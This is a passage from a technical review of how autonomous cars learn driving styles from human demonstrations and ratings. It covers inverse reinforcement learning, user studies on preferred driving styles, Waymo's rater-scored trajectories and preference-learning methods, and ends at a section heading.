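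Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the situation $s$, such as which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit something, and $w$ contains a weight for each feature. The vector $\mu(\pi)$ adds up the features that a policy $\pi$ collects over a drive, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1 so that later moments count less. The policy's total reward is $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A car that matches the driver's totals therefore does as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, even if it never learns the true weights. This holds only if the list includes everything the driver cares about.

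The algorithm finds such a policy in four steps.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Compute the best policy for those weights and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weights give the demonstrator more than a very small margin.

In the simulation, the car travelled at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all other traffic. It could use any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. One author demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds per style, and the researchers picked one of the resulting policies by inspection. The table shows the approximate share of time that the demonstrator and the learned policy spent in collisions and in the right lane.

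| Style | Collisions: driver / policy | Right lane: driver / policy | Learned weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0% | 60% / 60% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47% / 58% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29% / 27% | +0.108 |
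| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | +0.009 |

The weights have the signs one would expect, and for the driver who ignored other cars the weight on collisions is close to zero. Abbeel and Ng stress that the algorithm doesn't guarantee this, because it only has to match the totals. The demonstrations were unusually easy to interpret, since the demonstrator had decided on a goal beforehand and exaggerated it. Speed was fixed, so the simulation couldn't represent a driver who prefers to slow down and follow.

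Matching totals also changes what happens when two drivers disagree. Suppose one always keeps to the left lane and the other to the right. Averaging their positions puts the car in the middle of the road, but averaging their totals gives half the time in each lane, which a car can achieve. In Abbeel and Ng's scheme, the car can pick one of several policies at random at the start of a drive and follow it throughout. This keeps it from straddling a lane line or repeatedly switching policies, but which driver's preference the passenger gets is still random.

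Later work applied the idea to individual drivers. Kuderer and others used a learned cost function (a reward with the sign reversed) to give an automated car a personal style, according to Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERIC*. The margin method itself has mostly given way to a maximum-entropy model, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out. The model assigns a probability to every path $\tau$ a driver could take:

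$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{e^{-w\cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}$$

The vector $f(\tau)$ contains the path's features, $w\cdot f(\tau)$ is its cost, and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A path that costs one unit more than another is 37% as likely. Drivers therefore usually choose something close to the best path, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. Training raises the probability of the recorded paths, and the derivative of its logarithm is

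$$\nabla_w \log P=\mathbb{E}_{w}[f]-\bar f$$

where $\bar f$ is the average of the features in the recordings. Training stops when the model's expected features equal that average, so this method also matches feature totals. Many distributions would have the right averages, and this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds as little as possible beyond them.

### A driver who keeps one second and a driver who keeps two

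Following distance is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose a driver who keeps a headway of $h$ seconds pays a cost of

$$C(h)=a\,h+\frac{b}{h}$$

The term $ah$ grows with the gap and represents the nuisance of hanging back while others cut in. The term $b/h$ grows as the gap closes and represents danger. Their sum is smallest where its derivative, $a-b/h^2$, is zero, which is at $h=\sqrt{b/a}$. A driver who keeps a one-second gap therefore has $b/a=1$, and a driver who keeps a two-second gap has $b/a=4$.

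Pooling the two drivers and using their average gap of 1.5 seconds gives a ratio of 2.25, which describes neither of them. If half the recorded gaps are one second and half are two, the maximum-entropy model has to match an average of 1.5 for $h$ and 0.75 for $1/h$. The best fit is about $a=3.2$ and $b=5.0$, for which the most likely gap is 1.26 seconds. Because the model has one set of weights for everyone, it treats the difference between two consistent drivers as inconsistency in a single driver.

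Fitting each driver separately avoids this. The ratio $b/a$ then gives the driver's preferred gap, $h^*$, and larger weights with the same ratio mean the driver keeps closer to it. For small variations, the spread of the driver's gaps is about $\sqrt{h^*/(2a)}$. A driver whose gaps average one second with a spread of 0.2 seconds has $a$ and $b$ both near 12.5. Doubling both weights leaves the preferred gap the same and cuts the spread to 0.14 seconds.

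The learned weights can also predict behavior in conditions the driver never demonstrated. Suppose a wet road doubles the danger at any given gap. Replacing $b$ with $2b$ multiplies the best gap by $\sqrt2$, so the drivers should drop back to 1.4 and 2.8 seconds. A cloned policy with no recordings from wet roads has no basis for this change. But the prediction depends on the formula as well as the weights. If danger grows as $b/h^2$ instead, a suitable ratio of weights fits the same dry-road gap equally well, but doubling the danger lengthens the gap by 26% instead of 41%. Someone has to choose the formula before the learning starts, and recordings from dry roads can't show which choice was right.

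### Taste or misjudgement

So far, we have assumed that a driver who keeps a one-second gap wants a one-second gap. But suppose a driver wants two seconds and sees every gap as twice as long as it is. This driver closes up until the gap looks like two seconds, when it is actually one. The recordings are the same as those of a driver who wants one second and judges it correctly. Yet the inferred ratio should be 1 for one driver and 4 for the other, and a car with an accurate radar should keep a different gap for each.

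Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward $R$ (what the person wants) and a planner $p$ (everything that leads from wants to actions, including biases and mistakes). An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi=p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that connects them. The proof takes one line, because one can always define a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is. Applied to the one-second gap, this allows explanations such as these:

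| What the driver wants | How the driver gets from wants to actions |
|---|---|
| A one-second gap | Judges it correctly |
| A two-second gap | Sees every gap as twice its length |
| Nothing in particular | Always keeps one second, whatever the aim |
| The opposite of what the first driver wants | Always does what serves their own aim worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more recordings don't help. If nothing rules out any of the rewards, the possible loss is large whatever policy the car adopts. Under some reward, the car's loss is at least half the largest loss possible for any policy and reward.

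Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem, although science usually narrows down possible explanations that way and the last two rows of the table look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward, and they show that it favours the wrong rows. A program for "wants nothing and always does this" has to contain only the behaviour itself. A realistic account also has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, which makes the program longer. Reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity doesn't distinguish a person's aims from their opposite.

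This second result is less secure than the first. Program length depends on the programming language, so the result rests on the assumption that the language is a "reasonable" one. The claim that realistic accounts are always longer is also a conjecture, supported by arguments that human judgements of rationality are complicated and variable.

For driving, the extreme explanations do little harm, since no engineer will conclude that careful drivers are trying to crash and failing. The second row is a more practical worry because taste and misjudgement are both ordinary explanations. The maximum-entropy model in effect attributes the driver's gap to taste, because it allows for random errors around the preferred gap but not for consistent misjudgement in one direction. More recordings of a driver who misjudges this way would narrow the model's estimate around the wrong ratio.

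Researchers could show the true gap on the dashboard and see whether the driver drops back. If so, most people would conclude that the driver had been misjudging the distance. That conclusion still assumes that people act closer to their real wishes when they have accurate information. Someone could object that the number on the dashboard made the driver needlessly nervous. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and infer that people share many of them because they often agree about what others want. They argue that engineers have to supply these assumptions because no amount of recorded behavior can provide them.

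Asking the driver to ride in the car doesn't fully settle the matter either. A driver who mistakes a one-second following gap for two seconds will probably feel comfortable with it and may approve of it, even though they have less time to brake than they think.

### Fifty drivers on the same roads

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, fitted a planner to each of fifty people. The participants drove in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, a map and rear-view mirrors. Everyone drove the same four routes of about a kilometre, two of them eight times and the other two twice, for a total of 1,000 drives and 55 hours of recordings. The repeated drives show how much a person's driving varies on the same road.

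The researchers describe each drive by ten measurements, chosen because they vary most between drivers, and rescale them for each route. To compare two sets of drives, they use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and convert it into a similarity score:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)},\qquad \mathrm{score}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{MMD}}$$

The function $k$ is 1 for two identical drives and falls towards 0 the more they differ. The bars denote averages within set $x$, within set $y$ and between the two sets. The score is 1 if drives are as similar between the sets as within them, and it can't fall below 0.41 because $k$ lies between 0 and 1. Different sets of drives by the same person scored 0.941 on average. Drives by different people scored 0.681, which doesn't mean they were 68% similar, since the scale doesn't start at 0. Personal style is therefore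 quite stable in this simulator, at least on roads that the person drives repeatedly.

The personalisation has three stages.

1. Dong and colleagues train DiffusionDrive, the planner that StyleDrive and CausalDrive also built on, using simulated drives by a computer program.
2. They train a small network to predict the ten style measurements from a path and an overhead view of the road.
3. For each driver, they adjust only the last part of the planner, which outputs the path, so that its paths get the same style measurements as the driver's own.

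The last stage resembles inverse reinforcement learning in that a learned function scores the planner's behaviour. But this function describes how the person drove, whereas an inferred reward is supposed to explain why. The function could record a one-second gap as part of someone's style without indicating whether they wanted it.

Dong and colleagues' method scored 0.7055 in a comparison of training methods, against 0.6811 for behaviour cloning, 0.6796 for learning from preferences and 0.6591 for inverse reinforcement learning. They conclude that their method matches style more accurately than the alternatives. However, the same method averages 0.6800 in their main results, which is below the score for behaviour cloning, and the main text doesn't explain why this average differs from 0.7055. The paper gives few details about how the researchers set up the alternatives, so the low score for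 inverse reinforcement learning may reflect how they implemented it.

A personalised planner with a similarity score of 0.7055 is about as similar to its driver as another person picked at random (0.681), and far from the 0.941 that the driver scores against themselves. In the main results, personalisation raised the average score from 0.6652 to 0.6800, which is about 5% of the distance to 0.941. The improvement is small but consistent, with 84% of drivers getting a closer match on one route and 76% on the other. Some of the remaining distance may have nothing to do with style, since a planner's paths can differ in smoothness from any person's steering.

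The personalised planners also differ from one another, with average similarities of 0.638 and 0.672 on the two routes. Dong and colleagues take this as evidence that the planners learned individual habits instead of all converging on the driving each route requires. This does show that they didn't converge, but planners can differ from one another without each becoming more like its own driver. A stronger test would be whether each planner is more similar to its own driver than to the other 49.

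Dong and colleagues also compared personal training with training on groups of aggressive, normal or conservative drives. The group versions scored 0.61 to 0.62, lower than the 0.6652 of the planner with no personalisation. They conclude that such categories are too coarse, but coarseness alone wouldn't obviously make the match worse than it was without personalisation.

Finally, 50 people compared the personalised planner with the original. The personalised version was preferred by 38 people (76%) on one route and 36 (72%) on the other. The main text doesn't give the question they answered, and people might answer "Which one drives more like you?" differently from "Which one would you rather ride in?" The personalised planner also had a higher driving score in this simulator, 70.1 compared with 58.2, perhaps because it had trained further on similar roads. People may have preferred it because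 it drove better.

### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Fitting a car to its owner's driving assumes that the owner would like to ride with such a driver. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this assumption with fifteen students. In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel and a projection screen. In a later session, they sat as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of the route in four styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded. The students didn't know that one of the styles was their own.

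In pilot tests, people had recognised their own driving from quirks such as braking too early because the pedal was stiff. To disguise it, the researchers changed the scenery and the order of the tasks, adjusted the controls, and smoothed out some of the weaving within the lane.

The researchers gave each style a defensiveness score, which averages quantities such as headway, braking distance and speed in turns. Nine of the fifteen students preferred a style other than their own in at least one of four tasks. Across all tasks, the preferred style was more defensive than the student's own (p = 0.012). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the test used about sixty choices from only fifteen people, and choices by the same person are not independent.

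The preference also depended on the task. The two tasks with a significant difference were changing lanes ahead of a fast-approaching car and turning left after a red light. In a simpler lane change around a slow car, the students on average chose a style slightly more aggressive than their own, because several had left even more room than the defensive car did. One passenger complained that the car left more space than they would have, although the driving was their own.

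In Basu and colleagues' study, 80 to 93% of the students, depending on the task, preferred the driving style they thought was closest to their own. The correlation between the style they preferred and the style they thought was theirs was 0.86. But 46 to 67% of them failed to identify their own driving, and the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their actual style was only 0.40. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

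The causation behind the correlation of 0.86 could also run the other way. The students rated the cars for preference and for similarity in the same interview. Someone who thinks they are a good driver may first decide which car drives well and then judge that it drives like them. In that case, asking people to describe their own style would reveal something about their ideals but wouldn't help much to predict how they want to be driven.

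People can want a car to drive more defensively than they do without being mistaken in either preference. They leave a one-second gap when they drive but prefer two seconds as passengers. This is reasonable, because a driver knows when they are about to brake and a passenger doesn't. Basu and colleagues mention an earlier finding that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control. Even if inverse reinforcement learning worked perfectly, it would recover people's preferences as drivers, but the car should follow their preferences as passengers.

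A much larger survey gives a similar result, but its method is weaker because it relies on people's own accounts of how they drive, which may be wrong. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, written by Galoustian (2021) for Florida Atlantic University, reports that researchers there questioned 352 people about their own driving. Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021) reports that most preferred a car that would drive like a less aggressive version of themselves. This differs slightly from the simulator study, in which people wanted the style they believed they had. Both studies indicate that a faithful copy is often more aggressive than its owner would like.

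### Moving away from the owner's style

Schrum and colleagues built a system that copies how someone drives and can then make the copy more aggressive or more cautious, which would be useful if people want a modified version of their own driving.

The system, MAVERIC, represents each driver by three numbers. Given these numbers and the current traffic, neural networks predict the driver's speed, following distance and moment of changing lanes. Conventional controllers carry out the predictions within safety limits. During training, another small network learns to predict from the same three numbers how the driver scored on a questionnaire about aggressive driving. This creates a direction in the space of drivers along which aggressiveness increases. To make a car more aggressive than its owner, the researchers move the owner's numbers along that direction by 15 points on the questionnaire's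 scale, which runs from 11 to 55.

They trained the networks on driving by thirty people, four of them professional drivers who also demonstrated an aggressive and a cautious style. For the test, another 24 people, half of them members of the public, drove for about ten minutes on a two-lane highway in a moving simulator, with light traffic and a 55 mph limit. Afterwards they rode in a copy of their own style, an aggressive version, a cautious version and a version that kept their level of aggressiveness but changed other habits. The copy reproduced their speed with 94% accuracy and their headway and number of lane changes with about 80%.

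The direction worked mostly as intended. Drivers further along it drove faster, changed lanes more often and merged back with smaller gaps. The smallest gap they left behind a slower car didn't change, although tailgating is usually a sign of aggression. Schrum and colleagues suggest that impatient drivers didn't need to tailgate on this road because they could always overtake. So the meaning of "aggressive" here depends on the traffic the system learned from.

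More than 20% of participants preferred the aggressive version to the copy, and more than 25% preferred the cautious one. The cautious version was rated at least as competent as the copy by 62.5%, while 37.5% found the aggressive version more comfortable. A car that drove more cautiously for everyone would therefore have disappointed a sizeable minority. Some of the discontent with the copy may come from its imperfections, since a headway that is 80% accurate differs noticeably from the driver's own.

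Schrum and colleagues then looked for traits that predicted which driving style people preferred. People who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version above the copy for intelligence, competence and trust, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6. The researchers note that this contradicts earlier work in which aggressive drivers preferred calmer cars.

Conscientious people rated the cautious version above the copy, and the correlation was particularly strong for competence, at 0.71. The paper presents this as a preference for caution. But in its table, the correlations comparing the copy with the aggressive version have the same sign. Interpreted the same way as the result for fast drivers, this means conscientious people also rated the aggressive version above the copy. If the table is right, their ratings reflect a dislike of the copy more than a preference for caution.

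The third factor was perceived similarity. Participants gave higher ratings to cars that seemed to drive as they do, which agrees with Basu and colleagues, but the correlations were weak: 0.34 for intelligence, 0.27 for competence and 0.16 for trust. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 for trust, but with 96 ratings, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in eight.

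The researchers describe this part of their work as exploratory and make no causal claims, which seems right given 24 participants and dozens of possible correlations. Work at the University of Michigan also found a role for personality, but there riders felt safer when they believed that the car itself was agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable. They felt least safe when they scored high on these traits and the car scored lower. Openness to experience made no difference to how safe they felt, whereas in MAVERIC's results more open people were relatively more comfortable with the aggressive car. Personality probably matters, but these studies don't yet support a formula for setting following distance from a personality questionnaire.

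### Cruise control that copies its owner's gap

Kia already offers a cruise-control option called "Based on Driving Style". When it is on, the instrument cluster shows the following distance the driver has set, along with a distance level and a target distance based on how the driver drives. The manual's description of the display doesn't explain how the car calculates the level or the target.

Following distance is a sensible preference to learn first, because it is easy to measure and display, and an average of different gaps is still drivable. The system can also reproduce the owner's gap without modeling the motives behind it.

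Any system that learns a following gap from its owner needs a way to choose which recordings to use. The drivers around Ann Arbor kept longer headways on local roads than on highways, so a single average would put the car too close in town and too far back on the highway by the owner's standard. If two people share a car and one keeps a one-second gap while the other keeps two, the system would learn something in between unless it could identify the driver. In heavy traffic, other drivers keep cutting in, so the recorded gap is shorter than the one the owner was trying to keep.

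Copying the gap raises Basu and colleagues' question again, since someone using cruise control has handed over part of the driving and may want more room than they leave themselves. The display helps because the driver can see the learned distance and choose another. A person who keeps a one-second gap when driving by hand but sets the cruise control to two seconds has shown a preference that recordings of their own driving don't contain. Overrides provide similar information, and Tesla plans to have its cars remember them. Developers can also ask other people to rate possible paths, as Waymo has done, although a rater who isn't in the car can only judge what would be reasonable for someone in that situation.

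## Waymo's rated trajectories and preference training

Behaviour cloning treats the recorded path as the only right answer. If people instead rate several paths for the same scene, an early and a late lane change can both get full marks, and a planner doesn't lose points for choosing the one the recorded driver didn't. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, built around such ratings.

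### How Waymo chose the scenes and paths

The dataset contains 4,021 recordings of 20 seconds each. Waymo wanted scenes that rarely appear in planners' training, such as a flock of birds on the road or someone falling off a scooter. Software searched the company's driving logs for eleven kinds of scenario, including construction zones, debris and cars cutting in. From one batch of 6.4 million miles, the software kept about 0.1%, and people then discarded about 70% of that.

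Waymo's software drove in some of the recordings and people drove in the rest, so measuring a planner's distance from the recorded path would sometimes mean comparing it with another planner.

The ratings come from a five-step process.

1. A labeller watches the recording and picks the moment when the car has to make a decision, typically when it starts to brake or change lane.
2. An existing prediction model generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds.
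3. A program groups these paths by speed, acceleration and lane changes, and keeps a varied selection, usually fewer than twelve.
4. Trained raters choose three of them. One has to be appropriate, and the other two represent different and possibly worse behaviour.
5. The raters score each of the three from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. Raters take off two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They can take off more when a path has several faults. The best path in each scene scores at least 6.

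These scores resemble a driving examiner's marks more than a passenger's preferences. A rater who hates sitting behind lorries can't deduct points for that alone. Personal taste can still affect the efficiency score, because the rater has to decide whether a lane change was necessary.

Raters can also see how other road users moved later in the recording, but a planner has to decide without this information. Raters may mark a path down because a pedestrian stepped out two seconds later, even if nobody in the car could have expected it. This is similar to the imitation gap that Grislain and colleagues studied, except that here the raters have the extra information, rather than the drivers.

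Xu and colleagues do not report how often raters preferred another path to the recorded one, how many raters scored each scene, or how often the raters agreed. They describe taking the candidate paths from a model and don't mention adding the recorded path. Waymo has released the recorded paths and the ratings for 479 validation scenes, so other researchers could at least calculate a score for the recorded driving.

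### How close a plan has to be

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a planner's path with each of the three rated paths after three seconds and after five. For a rated path $i$ with rating $s_i$, the score at time $t$ is

$$q_i(t)=s_i\times 10^{-\max(d_i(t)-1,\;0)},\qquad d_i(t)=\max\big(x_i(t)/X,\;y_i(t)/Y\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the lengthwise and sideways distances between the two paths, and $X$ and $Y$ are the distances allowed in each direction. At speeds above 11 m/s, the planner may be 4 m off lengthwise and 1 m off sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 m and 1.8 m off after five. The allowances shrink at lower speeds, down to half. Within them, the planner gets the path's full rating, and outside them the score falls quickly. With the full allowances, a plan that is 2.7 m to one side of a path rated 10 scores 3.2 at five seconds. If it was within the allowances at three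 seconds, its average is 6.6. The lowest final score is 4.

In the paper, the planner gets the highest of the three scores. The official definition, on Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving* page, uses the score for the closest rated path. If a plan is within range of a path rated 10 but slightly closer to one rated 5, it scores 10 under the paper's rule and 5 under the official one.

A supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) describes a planner that drove fast through the space between a lane-keeping path and a lane-changing path and got the minimum score of 4. The score can therefore penalize the average of two reasonable actions, but it doesn't always. Suppose raters give 10 to staying in lane and 10 to a smooth lane change that takes five seconds, both at 30 m/s. A policy trained with squared error on the hundred drivers, sixty of whom move over, plans the average path. That path is 0.9 m from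 the lane change after three seconds and 1.4 m after five, both within the allowance, so the plan scores 10 even though it ends with the car across the lane line.

In the supplement, the researchers also tested whether RFS identifies good driving. They moved the car along the rated paths in the Waymax simulator while other vehicles reacted, and recorded results such as collisions, leaving the road and progress. RFS picked the path with the best results 82% of the time, compared with 51% for average distance error (ADE), the usual measure of distance from a single reference path. This is good evidence that the ratings reflect safety and progress. It is weaker evidence about choices between two safe paths, where people's tastes differ.

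### Whether the ratings change the ranking

Xu and colleagues plotted RFS against ADE for 19 planners and found only a mild relationship. WayNet had one of the lowest ADEs, at 2.8 m, but a lower RFS than most. HMVLM had one of the highest RFS values, although its ADE was higher than that of many other planners.

ADE on Waymo's leaderboard is the distance to the highest-rated path, so both ADE and RFS depend on the ratings. They differ because RFS accepts any of three paths and ignores small deviations, while ADE counts every metre of distance from one path. This comparison therefore doesn't show that raters disagreed with the recorded drivers.

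Distance error and RFS agree more closely for more recent planners. *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists both measures for ten planners, and the two rankings have a correlation of 0.83. The clearest exception is FROST-Drive, which has the largest distance error of the ten (3.57 m over five seconds) but a better RFS than three planners with errors below 3 m. RAP has the smallest distance error and the third-best RFS.

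### Using the score for training

Researchers also use the ratings to train planners, although Waymo has released them for only 479 scenes. *DriveMA* (2026) trains its planner with reinforcement learning. The planner names a manoeuvre and then outputs a path, and the path's RFS is the reward. Poutine, the best earlier system in the table, also used RFS as its reward, while AutoVLA used ADE. In *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, Seo and Joa (2026) took a model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, left it unchanged, and trained a small controller to adjust how strongly the reasoning affects the path.

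| System | RFS on the hidden test | Use of the score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and Joa | 8.135 | Trains the controller on 120 rated scenes |
| GGDriver | 8.110 | Trains a network to predict each candidate's RFS |
| *DriveMA*, larger version | 8.079 | Reward in reinforcement learning |
| Poutine | 7.986 | Reward in reinforcement learning |
| AutoVLA | 7.557 | None (reward is ADE) |

Xu and colleagues attribute Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to a reward that matches the test. This seems right, but training a planner on a measure should improve its score on that measure whether or not passengers would notice. The top system in the table leads Poutine by 0.15 points, which is equivalent to avoiding one minor fault in about every seven scenes. The smaller version of *DriveMA* scores 7.25 on the hardest scenes, which Waymo selected by hand, and 8.06 overall.

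*DriveMA* also applies its method to NAVSIM, using PDMS instead of RFS as the reward. The method can therefore train a planner to score well with Waymo's raters or on a formula written by engineers, depending on which score researchers use.

### TrajHF and the drivers who took over

Waymo's rubric doesn't specify how assertive a car should be when several paths are safe. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a planner an assertive driving style, which they call aggressive. Their system, TrajHF, uses data from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto.

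The researchers first trained a diffusion planner on up to six million examples of ordinary driving. Finding aggressive driving by manual annotation proved inefficient, so they turned to moments when drivers had taken over from the car. This left out cases where a driver disliked a manoeuvre but did not intervene. They sorted the interventions into six classes, such as "too aggressive" and "too conservative", and used them to find similar scenes. Rules then picked out the frames in which the driver changed speed or direction, and people checked a random sample. The resulting set has 4,489 clips.

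For each scene, the planner generates eight paths. The reward for a path $x$ is

$$R(x)=-\tfrac12\,\ell(x,x^{*})-\tfrac12\,\ell(x_{\mathrm{end}},x^{*}_{\mathrm{end}}),\qquad A_k=\frac{R(x_k)-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

where $x^{*}$ is the path that the person drove and $\ell$ is a distance error. The first term covers the whole path and the second only its end point. Training makes a path more likely if it is closer to the person's path than the average of the eight, so that $A_k$ is positive. A small additional term encourages the planner to keep producing the paths it generated before this training.

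This formula uses no rankings, although Li and colleagues introduce the problem in terms of ranked paths. The human feedback consists of deciding which recordings count as aggressive, and the formula then again treats the recorded path as the only right answer.

The reward also conflicts with the researchers' reasoning about evaluation. They reject distance error as a measure of style because a plan that overtakes a cyclist somewhat faster than the recorded driver did has a large error but is still aggressive. During training, however, the planner loses reward for this kind of difference. For the evaluation, five professional annotators compared pairs of paths without knowing which system had produced them. The table compares reinforcement learning with ordinary imitation of the same aggressive clips.

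| | Original planner | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, aggressive clips | 1.49 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Error of the closest candidate, aggressive clips | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Average error, ordinary clips | 1.04 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| Variety of candidates, aggressive clips | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Matched the style at least as well as the original | – | 65% | 75% |

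Reinforcement learning made the planner more aggressive without the loss of accuracy on ordinary clips that imitation caused. The 75% includes ties, however. The researchers also selected the 199 judged clips because the original planner deviated strongly from the intended style in them, which put it at a disadvantage. Annotators were asked which path fitted the aggressive style better, so their answers don't show which one people would rather ride in.

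The loss of variety is to be expected with this reward. Suppose the hundred drivers at the exit were all labelled aggressive, with sixty moving over by 3.5 m and forty staying in their lane. Li and colleagues' distance error is squared for small distances and absolute for larger ones. If the switch comes at 1 m and only the final sideways position counts, the average reward is highest at 2.8 m. A planner that had kept the two choices separate would therefore learn to concentrate on one position, in the new lane but 70 cm from its centre.

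TrajHF's best-known result, a PDMS of 94.0, is little evidence about human preferences. Li and colleagues describe preference training only on Li Auto's data. On NAVSIM, they generated 100 candidates per scene and filtered out unsuitable ones, and the high score seems to come from that process. They acknowledge that annotations can be subjective, inconsistent and costly. The experiments cover only one style, so they don't show what happens when the people giving feedback want different things.

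### A vote on when to change lane

Suppose a company asks 100 raters to rank three options for the motorway exit: change lane early, change lane late, or carry on to the next exit. Fifty-five rank them early, late, next exit. The other 45 rank them late, next exit, early.

Early wins a majority of raters against either late or the next exit. But the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, makes late the winner with 145 points, compared with 110 for early and 45 for the next exit.

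Preference learning usually gives each option a score $u$ and assumes that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

Training finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that these scores rank the options in the same order as the Borda count if raters compare every pair equally often. In the exit example, the late option scores 0.53 higher than the early one, which scores 0.99 higher than the next exit.

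| Comparison | Raters preferring the first | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Early or late | 55% | 37% |
| Early or next exit | 55% | 73% |
| Late or next exit | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the first comparison wrong because it uses one scale for all raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the model. Here, the hidden context is the rater's group. In real driving, it could also be whether the rater is in a hurry, or whether they imagine themselves as the driver or the passenger.

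Hidden context doesn't always change which option the model ranks highest. If raters agree about the options but sometimes misjudge them, and their errors are similar for every option, the errors average out and the model learns the right order. Problems arise when differences between raters affect some options more than others, as the difference between the two groups does.

The result also depends on which comparisons the company asks raters to make, and how often. If the company leaves out the next exit, which nobody ranks first, early beats late by 55 to 45. Early also gets the highest score if the company keeps all three options but has raters compare early with late more than 4.5 times as often as either of the other pairs. An engineer trying to save on labelling could make this choice without realizing that it decides when the car changes lane.

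Late may still be the better choice, since it is nobody's last choice and early is the last choice of 45 people, but that depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the majority value early at 1 and late at 0.9, while the minority value late at 1 and early at 0. The average value is then 0.55 for early and about 0.95 for late. But if the majority value late at only 0.1 and the minority value early at 0.9, just below the next exit, the averages are about 0.96 for early and 0.51 for late. Everyone's rankings are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of these averages from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

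Raters can also gain by misreporting what they want. If the 55 pretend to prefer the next exit to a late lane change, the early lane change wins with 110 points, against 100 for the next exit and 90 for the late change. If the 45 expect this and rank the next exit first, it wins with 145 points, although all 100 raters prefer a late lane change to it. Paid raters have little reason to misreport, but drivers might if their feedback trained their own cars.

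This proof applies directly to systems that learn a reward from pairs of paths, such as an earlier one for lane changes that Li and colleagues mention. Neither TrajHF nor the Waymo score uses that kind of preference model. Numerical ratings avoid some of the problem, because an average can reflect how strongly people feel if everyone uses the scale in the same way. But Waymo's dataset has only one score per path, so an 8 could mean that every rater saw the same fault, or that half gave 10 and half gave 6.

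### Learning how much people disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a distribution of scores instead of a single one. One version uses a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$:

$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores, and it can fit the exit example exactly. Late has a fixed score and the next exit has a lower one. Early has a score above both with probability 0.55 and below both with probability 0.45. This reproduces all three observed percentages, and it shows that the disagreement is about the early lane change.

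The researchers' main test used comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of them and the less harmful one in the other half, but the model's training data didn't indicate which criterion they had used. The researchers measured the share of variation in scores that the answers themselves explained. In the version with a mean and a spread, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. In the other version, the shares were 63%, 53% and 41%. The method therefore detected the mixture in both versions, but the percentages differ so much between versions that they are more useful for comparing datasets than as absolute measures.

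The distribution alone does not determine what the car should do. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest avoiding options that risk a very low score. In their test, they judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. With the fixed set of scores, this reduced how often the model preferred a harmful answer from 32% to 13% of cases, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. At the exit, the same rule would choose the late lane change, because 45% of the early option's distribution lies below both alternatives.

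That caution makes sense when a low score means harm, but at the exit a low score may only mean annoyance, and the rule would then override the preference of 55 people to spare 45. The company could instead ask the passenger when the scores vary widely, since the distribution doesn't show which group that passenger belongs to.

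## Tesla's driving profiles and the gap between common practice and law

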